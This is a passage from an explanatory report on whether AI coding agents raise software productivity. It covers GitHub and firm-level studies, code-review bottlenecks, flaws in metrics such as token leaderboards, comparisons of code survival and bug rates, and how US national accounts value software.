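The release figures are also limited to developers who had issued a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, about 12% of the agent users in the sample, so they exclude anyone whose first release came with an agent's help. Results varied by tool, too. Releases rose 29% among Claude Code users but hardly at all among users of Codex or GitHub's interactive agent, perhaps because different kinds of developers chose each tool.

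### Checks for bias

Developers may adopt a tool just as they get busier, which would bias the results. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same comparison on two products without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker. Commits jumped after people adopted either one. The GitHub Pro effect then faded, while the Docker effect settled at 23%. Docker may itself help developers, so 23% is a rough upper limit on this bias. That is small compared with the 109% effect for interactive agents, but not with the 36% for autocomplete.

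Adopters and their partners had followed similar trends before adoption. Randomised trials of autocomplete at three companies found a 26% rise in pull requests. The estimate here is lower, at 11%, but within the trials' margin of error.

Gains for GitHub Pro and Docker were much smaller at every stage, but they also shrank somewhat from one stage to the next. Some of the shrinkage may therefore occur whenever developers become more active, whatever the cause.

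The study covers only public code. In November 2025, 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent could be identified from public traces, and 73% of their use of it was public. The results describe these developers fairly well but provide little information about the other three-quarters of users. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own staff and most of what they sell to other businesses.

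### New apps and their users

A release may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser add-ons rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, though growth began before agents arrived. New Google Play apps, after a long decline to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, recovered to about 60,000. They found no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

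Total early use did not rise with the number of apps. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals for Apple and Google Play were about the same in 2025 as in 2024, and the total for Chrome kept falling. During 2025, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome add-ons with fewer than 10 downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

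The figures don't establish Demirer and colleagues' conclusion that the extra apps failed to serve even small groups of users better. The share of Apple apps that reached 10 ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but the number reaching 10 would still have grown if new apps increased by more than half. Apple's monthly total of new apps had at least doubled by April 2026, so more apps may have found a small audience even though a smaller share of them did.

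Low use could mean that the new apps were poor, or that people had no more time than before to discover and try apps. Three months is also a short time for an app to gain users. Ratings are a particularly rough measure of use because many people use an app without rating it.

### A model of the bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage needs two inputs: the output of the previous stage and the effort of turning it into something larger, such as assembling lines of code into a working change or changes into a release. AI can make people faster at a stage or do the work itself while people check it, but unchecked AI work has no value in the model.

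Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, while people's effort at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output is then multiplied by:

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Theta (θ) measures how much a stage depends on the one before. If θ is 0.5, a 1% increase in code raises the next stage's output by about 0.5%. Sigma (σ), the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. When σ is close to zero, more code is almost useless without more people to work on it, but when σ is above 1, plentiful code can largely replace their effort.

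Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. Suppose, for illustration, that θ is 0.5 and AI doubles the amount of code, so A is 2. Then A^ρ is 1/8, and the expression in the bracket is 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5, or 0.5625. Raising this to the power of −1/3 gives 1.21, so the next stage produces about 21% more.

With ten times as much code, the increase is about 26%. Unlimited code would give about the same increase, because A^ρ is already close to zero and can't fall below it. This ceiling depends heavily on σ. It would be 100% if σ were 0.5 and 700% if σ were 0.75.

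The value of θ that best fits the autocomplete results is 0.75. Starting with the 228% rise in lines and applying the formula five times gives these predictions:

| Stage | Predicted rise | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 55% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

With these values, the model predicts that even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%. Interactive agents raised them by 20%, so if the model is right, agents must also help with later stages. The agents' effects on files, commits and pull requests were about three times as large as the model predicts for a tool that only writes lines of code.

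The close fit is only weak evidence for the model, because Demirer and colleagues chose two values to match five results and assumed the same values apply at every stage. They also held people's effort fixed, but a developer who saves time writing code may spend it on testing and review. The gains could also shrink if AI makes minor ideas easier to try and developers write a lot of code they never intend to release.

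### Finished work inside companies

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied private company code using Jellyfish's records of about 700,000 workers at 718 firms. The August version of the paper covers January 2021 to March 2026. They measured how each firm changed after it adopted AI tools and subtracted the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted them.

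This method assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed similarly. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long security checks, legal approval and small trials take. The comparison would still mislead if well-run firms both approved tools faster and improved faster for other reasons.

AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

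Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks that firms marked as resolved in Jira, a program for tracking work, and the completed "epics", which are whole features or projects. Firms mark a task as resolved once its code is live. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither rise was statistically significant, and the results rule out an increase of more than 12%. Tasks might have become larger, which would hide a rise in output, so Chen and Stratton trained a program to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

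The extra code may still have led to more finished work. The August results can't exclude a 12% rise, which would be about half the rise in pull requests.

### The queue for review

Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of their paper, reports that after firms adopted agents, reviews took 49% longer and comments per pull request rose 35%. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25%. There were also 123 pull requests after adoption for every 100 before, so the number sent back rose from 13 to about 31.

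Pull requests didn't become significantly larger, so Pipeline Mag infers that the code needed more repair. Reviewers may also have become stricter. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that after AI-written commits caused outages, a new rule required senior colleagues to approve AI-generated code. Only one person could approve changes on that engineer's project, and that person had time to look at the engineer's work about once a week. Better AI models would produce fewer faulty drafts, but they wouldn't give the reviewer more time unless the firm also relaxed its rule.

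Developers report similar delays. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. According to Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026), 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Reviews had become slower for 38% of respondents and faster for 25%. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so benefits from such findings.

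Two-thirds of LeadDev's respondents said that pull requests had become larger, though they had not in Chen and Stratton's data. The software company Assembled reports in *Code review bottlenecks* that its own pull requests became 2.5 times as large, and that the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to more than 16 hours in May 2026.

Faster review would not remove every delay. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, lists product decisions, compliance and release procedures among the older limits on shipping software. It cites data on 28 million automated runs from CircleCI, a service that builds and tests code. Developers were very active on their own branches, but activity on the main version of the code was flat or falling.

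### Jobs at the firms studied

Even if agents left output unchanged, firms could save money by employing fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no clear sign that agents had reduced employment by March 2026. Using LinkedIn profiles, they ruled out a reduction of more than 2.9% in firms' total employment.

The estimate for engineers, based on counts of active workers in Jellyfish's records, is less precise. It rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so agents could have eliminated one engineering job in ten without the study detecting it. The results also don't cover jobs at other firms, such as a supplier that lost work because its customer started using agents.

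### Individual developers and whole firms

Agents raised lines of code by several hundred per cent in the GitHub study but by only 30% in the study of firms. Much of this gap arises because the studies define adoption differently. Demirer and colleagues measured people who used a tool themselves, while Chen and Stratton counted everyone at a firm that had introduced one. If a third of a firm's developers use agents and double their output, and all the developers previously wrote the same amount, the firm's output rises by only a third.

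A firm's total code output also depends most on its busiest developers, whose commits had the smallest percentage increase on GitHub. Public code includes many personal projects, where an agent can quickly add thousands of lines to very little existing code. The smaller percentage increases found at firms are therefore a better guide to how much more code a company can expect.

The two studies agree more closely on how much of the gain reaches finished software. On GitHub, interactive agents raised pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, about a third as much. The same ratio at the 718 firms would have meant about 7% more completed work, well below the 12% limit. This comparison is rough because releases and Jira tasks are different measures of output.

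Developers can merge their own code on personal projects without waiting for a colleague, but gains still shrank on GitHub. This suggests that review by colleagues is only part of the explanation. Developers also have to decide what to build, test it and prepare it for release.

### Newer models

Both studies' data end in March 2026, before the latest models came out and before agents' share of new pull requests on GitHub rose from 17% to more than 40%. Better models might produce code that needs less repair, so more of it would become finished software.

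Chen and Stratton updated their paper on November 14 with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the new results:

| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved tasks | No significant rise; more than 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significant |
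| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The August finding of no significant rise in finished work is out of date. The new estimate is above the upper limit of the August estimate. Newer models, longer experience with agents, and the change in the sample of firms may each have contributed to the difference.

Finished work still grew less than code, with resolved tasks rising a little over a third as much as pull requests, close to the proportion on GitHub. Pull requests waited about 60% longer for review to start, and the review then took 58.5% longer. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, so firms don't seem to have finished more work by accepting more bugs.

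On GitHub, newer models clearly increased the amount of code. Demirer and colleagues tracked people who had adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, and their commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Releases may not have increased along with commits. Pipeline Mag reports figures that may come from a later version of the study, with more than 500,000 developers. In those figures, the combined rise in commits is 240% instead of 180%, but the rise in releases is still 30%.

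### Time to reorganise

Firms may also need time to change how they work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and reached the goal after ten months.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 50% to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so the researchers couldn't tell whether AI had caused it. Better models and AI reviewers may have helped all developers, including those who didn't use AI to write code.

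Time alone made little difference to the average gain, which was 32% three months after a developer started using AI, 27% after six months and 41% after nine. The gain varied much more with how heavily developers used AI. Throughout the first nine months, the top quarter of users opened about three times as many pull requests as in the month before they started, while light users gained nothing. The gain was also much larger in repositories created since 2022 (44%) than in older ones, where the estimate of 12% could be due to chance.

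The company's record supports the argument that a study of the first few months can miss much of the gain. He and colleagues had no records of completed tasks, so they couldn't tell whether customers received twice as much software. But they found that pull requests had become larger and that developers had produced more new features and more bug fixes, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

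Other firms have started to move people towards the bottleneck. In the November results that Woodruff reports, Chen and Stratton estimate that agents reduced firms' coding labour by 22.7% and increased their review labour by 43.4%. Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer recommends smaller teams and more resources for merging, releasing and maintaining software.

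A delay before gains reach company accounts would also be normal for a new technology. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives about AI in general. They found a "productivity paradox" like those of earlier technologies and think it reflects a delay in revenue. But most firms had done little more than buy subscriptions, and those that change nothing else may not see gains just by waiting.

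### AI reviewers

If agents could review code as well as write it, the queue might disappear. By March 2026, nearly 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's August data had used AI review tools, but the tools were used on only 10.8% of pull requests, according to Pipeline Mag.

LeadDev's survey found wider use of AI review. Kerner reports that 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. But 82% said that developers still checked most or all AI-generated code before merging it. These checks may not be thorough, since 58% of respondents said they understood what an AI-generated change was meant to do but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

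The company that He and colleagues studied went much further. By April 2026, about 90% of its pull requests were labeled as written by AI. The number of pull requests had tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by half. AI tools reviewed about 84% of pull requests, up from 19%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

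Reviewing this way let the company merge far more code. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code would be to maintain. Human review remained slow. After the company set its goal, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others of the same size to get from first human review to merging.

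According to Woodruff, the model in Chen and Stratton's November paper projects that software output would rise by 57.8% by 2031 and then level off if review continued at its current pace. If review sped up as quickly as coding, the rise would be 341.4%. Woodruff warns that this gives firms a strong reason to shorten reviews, and that approval times would fall whether reviewers understood changes faster or stopped reading them.

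## What measures of software productivity can and cannot show

Approval times, like many other measures, can improve without any benefit to users. Productivity is the value of what people produce divided by the labour and other resources they use. The value of software is hard to measure, so companies count things that tend to rise with it, such as pull requests or releases. AI changes many of these counts directly, whether or not the software becomes more useful.

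| Measure | What it records | How AI can change it without a real gain | What it can still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Text added or changed | Longer code for the same job | How much code a team must maintain |
| Commits | Saved changes | Agents save their work at different intervals from people | Whether a project is active |
| Pull requests | Sets of changes proposed or merged | Work split differently, or more trivial changes | The load on reviewers |
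| Completed tickets | Tasks a team marks as done | Smaller tasks, or tasks nobody would have listed before | Finished work, if the size of tasks stays the same |
| Delivery speed | How often or how soon changes go live | Smaller batches, or less checking | How long users wait for a finished change |
| Change failure rate | Share of changes that need urgent repair | Many trivial changes lower it, and larger changes raise it | How reliable releases are, if the number of failures is known too |
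| Hours saved | Developers' estimates | Guesswork, or savings on work nobody needed | Where developers find AI useful |
| Revenue per engineer | Sales divided by engineering staff | Job cuts or price rises | Whether sales outgrow engineering staff over several years |

### Counting finished work

Companies can adjust their counts for the size of each piece of work, but AI complicates the adjustment. DX's complexity-weighted count of pull requests rose 37% in a year, from 1.42 to 1.94 per engineer per week. Pull requests nearly doubled in size over the same period. DX suggests that wordy AI code and over-engineered solutions are two of the reasons. Weighting by complexity may give a developer extra credit for an over-engineered change, so some of the 37% could come from unnecessary complexity.

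DX also measures how long new developers take to merge their first ten pull requests. The time fell from 39 to 33 days in late 2025 and was less than half its level in early 2024. DX considers the drop one of AI's clearest benefits. But a new employee can now have an agent write ten pull requests before learning how the system works, so the measure is now a weaker sign that someone has settled in.

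Completed tickets are closer to what a company wants, but counts of them are hard to interpret if tasks change in size. Chen and Stratton checked for this, and few companies do. Uber instead counts features shipped per engineer, according to DX. Customers are more likely to notice a feature than a pull request, but the team still decides what counts as one feature.

### Speed and failures

Medium-sized companies in DX's data deployed new versions 26%, 68% and 61% more often in three successive quarters. If those rates compound, deployments more than tripled. Weighted pull requests across all companies rose by only 37%, so much of the increase probably came from releasing work in smaller batches. Users don't get three times as much software, though they may get each change sooner.

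The change failure rate is the usual check on speed. DX uses a benchmark of 4% and finds that some companies' rates have risen or fallen by as much as three percentage points. Chance could explain many of these swings. A company that deploys 100 times a quarter, with a constant 4% risk of failure, will usually have between two and six failures, so its rate can easily move by two points. For a company that deploys 2,500 times a quarter, chance would typically move the rate by only 0.4 points.

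DX believes that AI has amplified these swings, which began before AI tools were common. DX can't establish this from its data, because nearly all the companies now use AI, so it no longer has a comparison group.

The number of failures can also rise while the failure rate stays the same. If a company goes from 100 deployments a quarter to 300 and its failure rate stays at 4%, it has 12 failures a quarter instead of 4. Whether users are worse off depends on how disruptive each failure is and how long it takes to fix. DX found that recovery times had tended to get longer.

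### Hours saved and money earned

In early 2026, developers told DX that AI saved them an average of 3.9 hours a week. By the second quarter, heavy users reported saving about six hours, though DX's summary gives that as the average for everyone. Even if developers saved six hours of a 40-hour week and spent them on more of the same work, they would produce 18% more. That is about half of the 37% rise in weighted pull requests, so either developers underestimated the time they saved or weighted pull requests rose more than the amount of work did.

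The same developers didn't feel they were delivering faster. Their rating of delivery speed stayed between 67% and 70% for four quarters. As in METR's first trial, a developer's impression of speed is a poor substitute for a measurement, but the two answers may also describe different things, since AI can save someone an hour of typing while the finished change still waits two days for review.

DX argues that this friction cancels some of the gain. It estimates that each engineer loses about 10 hours a year for every one-point fall in its developer experience index, which fell from 67 to 65. By those figures, each engineer would lose 20 hours a year, or about a ninth of the roughly 180 hours saved at 3.9 hours a week over 46 weeks.

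DX also reports that developers spend about 58% of their time on new features, almost the same share as a year earlier. That share could stay the same even if AI raised output. If AI doubled the speed of both new work and maintenance, a team would deliver twice as many features with the same split of time.

Revenue per engineer does not rely on guesses about time, but it depends on much more than software. A company with $100 million in sales and 200 engineers earns $500,000 per engineer. If it lays off 40 engineers and sales hold steady for a year, the figure rises to $625,000, even if the remaining staff build less and customers start leaving the year after.

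Revenue per engineer also leaves out what the company spends on AI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker that profits from such spending, has said that something is wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 isn't using $250,000 worth of AI (O'Brien, 2026, *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*). A company that followed this advice would spend 50% more per engineer.

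### When a measure becomes a target

A measure loses meaning once people work to raise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Heavy AI use is a rough sign that an employee has found work that AI can do, until the company starts ranking staff by it. The easiest way to climb the ranking is then to give AI work that nobody needs, which raises use without adding useful output.

Amazon employees had built a leaderboard, KiroRank, that rewarded the use of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that staff were running trivial tasks to inflate their token counts. Some gave AI agents unnecessary jobs, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*.

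Amazon shut down KiroRank, its AI leaderboard, on May 29. HRD's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* quotes Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, telling staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Amazon told Fortune (2026) that KiroRank was a test version that only some employees used, and that the company discourages using token counts to measure productivity. The accounts of pointless tasks all come from the Financial Times, which cited insiders, but Treadwell's message suggests that managers saw the same problem.

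Other companies had similar trouble. Gergely reports in *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend* that developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce deliberately wasted tokens to reach usage figures they treated as targets. O'Brien reports that by July employers were looking for cheaper AI because their costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity.

A measure can stay useful after it becomes a target. He and colleagues studied a company whose developers met a target for merged pull requests without just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The researchers could tell only because they also measured the size and purpose of the changes. A company that sets a target needs at least one other measure that would get worse if staff cheated.

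### Easier to read, harder to trust

Quality is an obvious choice for that second measure, but it is hard to measure. DX asks developers how easy their code is to understand and modify, which it calls maintainability, and how confident they are that a change won't break anything. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, maintainability rose by 3.8% and confidence fell by 6.1%, although the two had usually moved together.

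Higher maintainability ratings and lower confidence could both be accurate. Maintainability ratings may partly reflect help from the AI tool, since a developer who can ask it to explain an unfamiliar file will find the file easier to understand even if the code is no better than before. Confidence may have fallen because developers merge code they didn't write, or because larger changes have more ways to go wrong. Neither rating measures how often the software fails.

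### How long code lasts

The analytics firm GitClear measures churn, the share of lines of code that developers revert or update within two weeks of writing them. Rahman and colleagues report that GitClear analyzed about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and found that churn rose as AI assistants spread. That pattern alone can't show whether the AI-written lines were the ones that changed.

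Two weeks is also a short time. In Rahman and colleagues' own data on 215 projects, half of the lines that developers eventually changed had lasted about 40 days or more.

Studies that compare agent code directly with human code disagree. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed lines of code in 182 active open-source projects for up to 13 months. Rahman and colleagues compare it with other studies, including one by Popescu and colleagues and one by Kraishan, in a November 2026 review of methods.

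| Study | What it followed | For how long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | All the lines a commit added | Up to 3 weeks | Human code more often stayed intact |
| Kraishan | The most-changed file in each pull request | 90 days | Some agents' code changed less than human code, and the rest about as much |
| Xia and Miller | Each line | Up to 13 months | No clear difference |
| Rahman and colleagues | Each line, with every pull request given equal weight | At least 5 months | Agent code changed somewhat later |

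The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Popescu and colleagues checked whether every line of a commit survived. A 500-line commit fails that test if one line changes. Agents' commits tend to be larger than people's, so the test may put agents at a disadvantage.

Raw survival rates can mislead in the other direction. In Xia and Miller's data, 76% of agent lines and 66% of human lines were still unchanged at the end, but the agent lines were newer on average, so developers had had less time to change them. After adjusting for age, project and file type, Xia and Miller estimated that agent lines changed at an 11% higher rate than human lines, with a plausible range from 15% lower to 45% higher.

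In their November paper, Rahman and colleagues applied five published methods to their own data. Changing one part of each method changed the result. Code from developer-supervised agents, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code under almost every method. The evidence doesn't support the idea that agent code is generally disposable.

Long survival doesn't prove that code is good. A line may last because it works, because nobody uses the feature it supports, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

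### Bug fixes and security flaws

Why code was changed is better evidence of its quality than when it was changed. Xia and Miller found that within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines, compared with 2.7% of human-written lines. In their main model, the correction rate was 49% higher for agent-written lines, with a plausible range from 5% to 112%.

The result depends on correctly identifying which changes are corrections. Xia and Miller used keywords and other rules to identify them, then a language model for unclear cases. One of them labelled 100 commits by hand, and the labels closely matched the program's. But when Rahman and colleagues tried the approach on their own projects, the result depended on how they classified changes. Their language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, while simple keyword rules did much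 worse.

Keyword rules can create a false difference between agent and human commits. For example, a program that looks for "auth" as a sign of security work will also find it in "Co-authored-by", the line that many agents add to their commits.

Corrections might also increase because agents make them easier, so that teams fix small faults they would once have left alone. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made nearly half of the bug fixes to agent code. People made the rest, though, and projects with a larger share of agent code in one month devoted a larger share of their human commits to corrections in the next.

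Projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review tended to change agent code sooner, relative to human code. For each 10-percentage-point increase in that share, the relative rate of change was about 6% higher. The estimate only just reached statistical significance, and the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

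Xia and Miller also ran automatic security checks on each commit. Agent code had 1.14 times as many possible flaws per line as human code, and 1.51 times as many rated severe. Some will be false alarms, and even a severe warning doesn't mean that an attack has succeeded.

Counting possible flaws per line can understate the problem when agents write longer code for the same job. If an agent uses 1,500 lines where a person would use 1,000, and has 1.14 times as many possible flaws per line, the same feature will have 71% more of them.

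### How national accounts value software

National accounts, the official statistics behind gross domestic product (GDP), have to put a money value on software, including software that nobody sells. *AI and the rise of software investment* (Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond, 2026) describes the three types in the US figures: prepackaged software, which is sold off the shelf; custom software, which a supplier adapts to one customer's needs; and own-account software, which a business makes for itself.

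The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) values the first two types from suppliers' sales. Own-account software has no price, so BEA adds up what it cost to make, using figures on programmers' jobs and pay. BEA's methods handbook, *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), sets out these rules.

Suppose a company's software team costs $2 million a year and builds 10 internal tools. The next year, with AI, the team builds 20 equally good tools for the same total cost. Current-price output, which uses each year's own prices, is $2 million in both years, although the company got twice as much software.

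Statisticians then divide by a price index to see how much of a change is real. In the example, the cost of a tool has fallen from $200,000 to $100,000. An index that captured this drop would fall by half, and real output would double to $4 million in the first year's prices.

BEA's index is a weighted average of the price of prepackaged software and an index of what it costs to make software, which is based mainly on wages. The combined index isn't designed to measure the cost of each tool. BEA lowers the cost index to allow for rising productivity, but it bases that adjustment mainly on a productivity index from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), not on a count of what software teams produce.

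The handbook gives the same method for custom software. BEA's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* shows the index for custom software falling 0.7%, from 89.3 in 2023 to 88.6 in 2024. With such an index, the team's real output would rise from $2 million to about $2.01 million. The accounts would record growth of 0.7%, although the number of tools had doubled.

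The index would fall faster if vendors cut their prices. If the two parts had equal weight, a 10% fall in packaged software prices and a 2% rise in the adjusted cost index would lower the whole index by 4%. The team's measured output would then rise by about 4%, still far short of doubling.

The accounts can also show output falling when productivity has risen. Suppose AI lets half the team build the original 10 tools for $1 million. Current-price output and hours worked both fall by half, so measured output per hour stays the same, even though each remaining developer builds twice as much.

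Useful tools can still raise GDP elsewhere. If a wholesaler's new ordering system lets the same staff ship more goods, the accounts will show the extra sales as a gain in wholesaling, but the figures won't link that gain to the software.

### The latest official figures

American businesses invested $97.4 billion in own-account software, which they make for their own use, in 2024, up from $75.3 billion in 2020, according to BEA's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*. Because BEA values this software at cost, the 29% rise shows that companies spent more making it. The amount of software they made may have grown by more than 29%, or by less if programmers' pay rose faster than their output.

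BEA's *Contributions to percent change in real private fixed investment* shows that all three types of software together added 1.45 percentage points to the growth of real private fixed investment in 2025, up from 0.87 points in 2024. Software had added about 1.8 points in both 2021 and 2022, before AI coding tools were widespread, so the 2025 figure isn't unusually high. The contribution figure also measures how much software businesses acquired, not how productively anyone wrote it.

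Maharaj and colleagues, economists at BLS, report that total factor productivity, which compares output with the labour and capital used to produce it, rose by 1.1% from 2019 to 2024. Their wording doesn't make clear whether this is the total rise or a yearly rate. The period ends before coding agents spread, and the figure isn't specific to software firms.

The industry group closest to software production that Maharaj and colleagues discuss combines software publishers with newspaper and book publishers. This group more than doubled its investment in prepackaged and own-account software in 2022. Maharaj and colleagues link the growth of software investment to AI, but ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022, so chatbots can't explain much of that year's increase.

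Prices can also indicate productivity. If the prices of a firm's inputs rise by 3% but it can raise its own prices by only 1% without losing profit, it must be getting about 2% more from the same inputs. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) looked for this pattern in 61 American industries. In 2022 and 2023, prices grew by 2.3% a year in the industries that used AI most and by 5.6% in the rest.

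Highfill and Samuels, who work at BEA, don't claim that AI caused the difference. Energy and food prices rose sharply in 2022 and affected some industries far more than others. Their method also can't detect gains in own-account software, because BEA's price index for it already includes an assumed rise in productivity. Arora (2026), BEA's director, lists AI's effect on productivity among the subjects that statistical agencies are still working through.

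### Small, delayed or unmeasured gains

The figures fit three explanations. AI's gains in software may be small, they may take years to appear, or they may already exist where the statistics don't capture them.

The case for small gains rests on completed tasks, which grew far less than code did in Chen and Stratton's November results. Gaps in national accounts can't explain the difference, because Chen and Stratton used companies' own records. However, those records don't show whether the tasks became more valuable, and most of the companies had used agents for only a short time.

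The best evidence for a delay comes from manufacturing. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used census data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. They found a J-curve, in which productivity falls after a company adopts AI and rises later. Businesses that used one standard deviation more AI had 1.33% lower total factor productivity. An estimate designed to isolate AI's own effect was a loss of about 44%, but it applies only to businesses on the margin of adopting AI, and McElheran and colleagues warn against applying it to digitally advanced companies.

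Economists have two explanations for such a dip. One is that productivity is mismeasured. While staff reorganise their work, statistics include their hours but not the value of the new arrangements, so productivity looks lower than it is. The other is that the change actually disrupts production. McElheran and colleagues found direct signs of disruption, including job cuts, larger stocks of unfinished goods and new spending on robots. At older plants, about half of the loss was tied to dropping management practices that had worked well.

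Some plants saw gains later. Among younger plants, those that used more AI had about 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. But this comparison covers only businesses that survived, so it overstates the eventual gains for all adopters.

How far this applies to coding tools is uncertain. A software company doesn't need robots or a new production line to use an agent, so its dip could be shorter. But it does need to change how it reviews and tests code, and older companies may find that as hard as older factories found their own changes.

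The argument that statistics miss the gains is strongest for tools that firms build in-house, because of how the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) values them. Brookings, an American research institute, adds that many AI services are free or come with existing products at no extra charge. Users save time or get better results, but measured output doesn't rise.

The three explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions:

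| Explanation | What further data should show |
|---|---|
| Small gains | Companies that have used agents for several years finish little more work of the same size and quality than they would have without them |
| Delayed gains | The same companies speed up after they reorganise, and early adopters pull ahead even when researchers include those that failed |
| Unmeasured gains | The cost of building the same tools falls much faster than the official price index, and staff get more done with them |

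Researchers could check the last prediction by running the test that Malo and colleagues propose for internal tools every year on the same list of tools. Highfill and Samuels call for a similar approach to companies' AI spending, with price indexes that hold quality constant. If the cost of the listed tools fell by half in a year while BEA's index fell by 1%, the accounts would be missing most of the growth in own-account software. Researchers would still have to check whether staff used the tools, since unused tools add nothing to a company's output.
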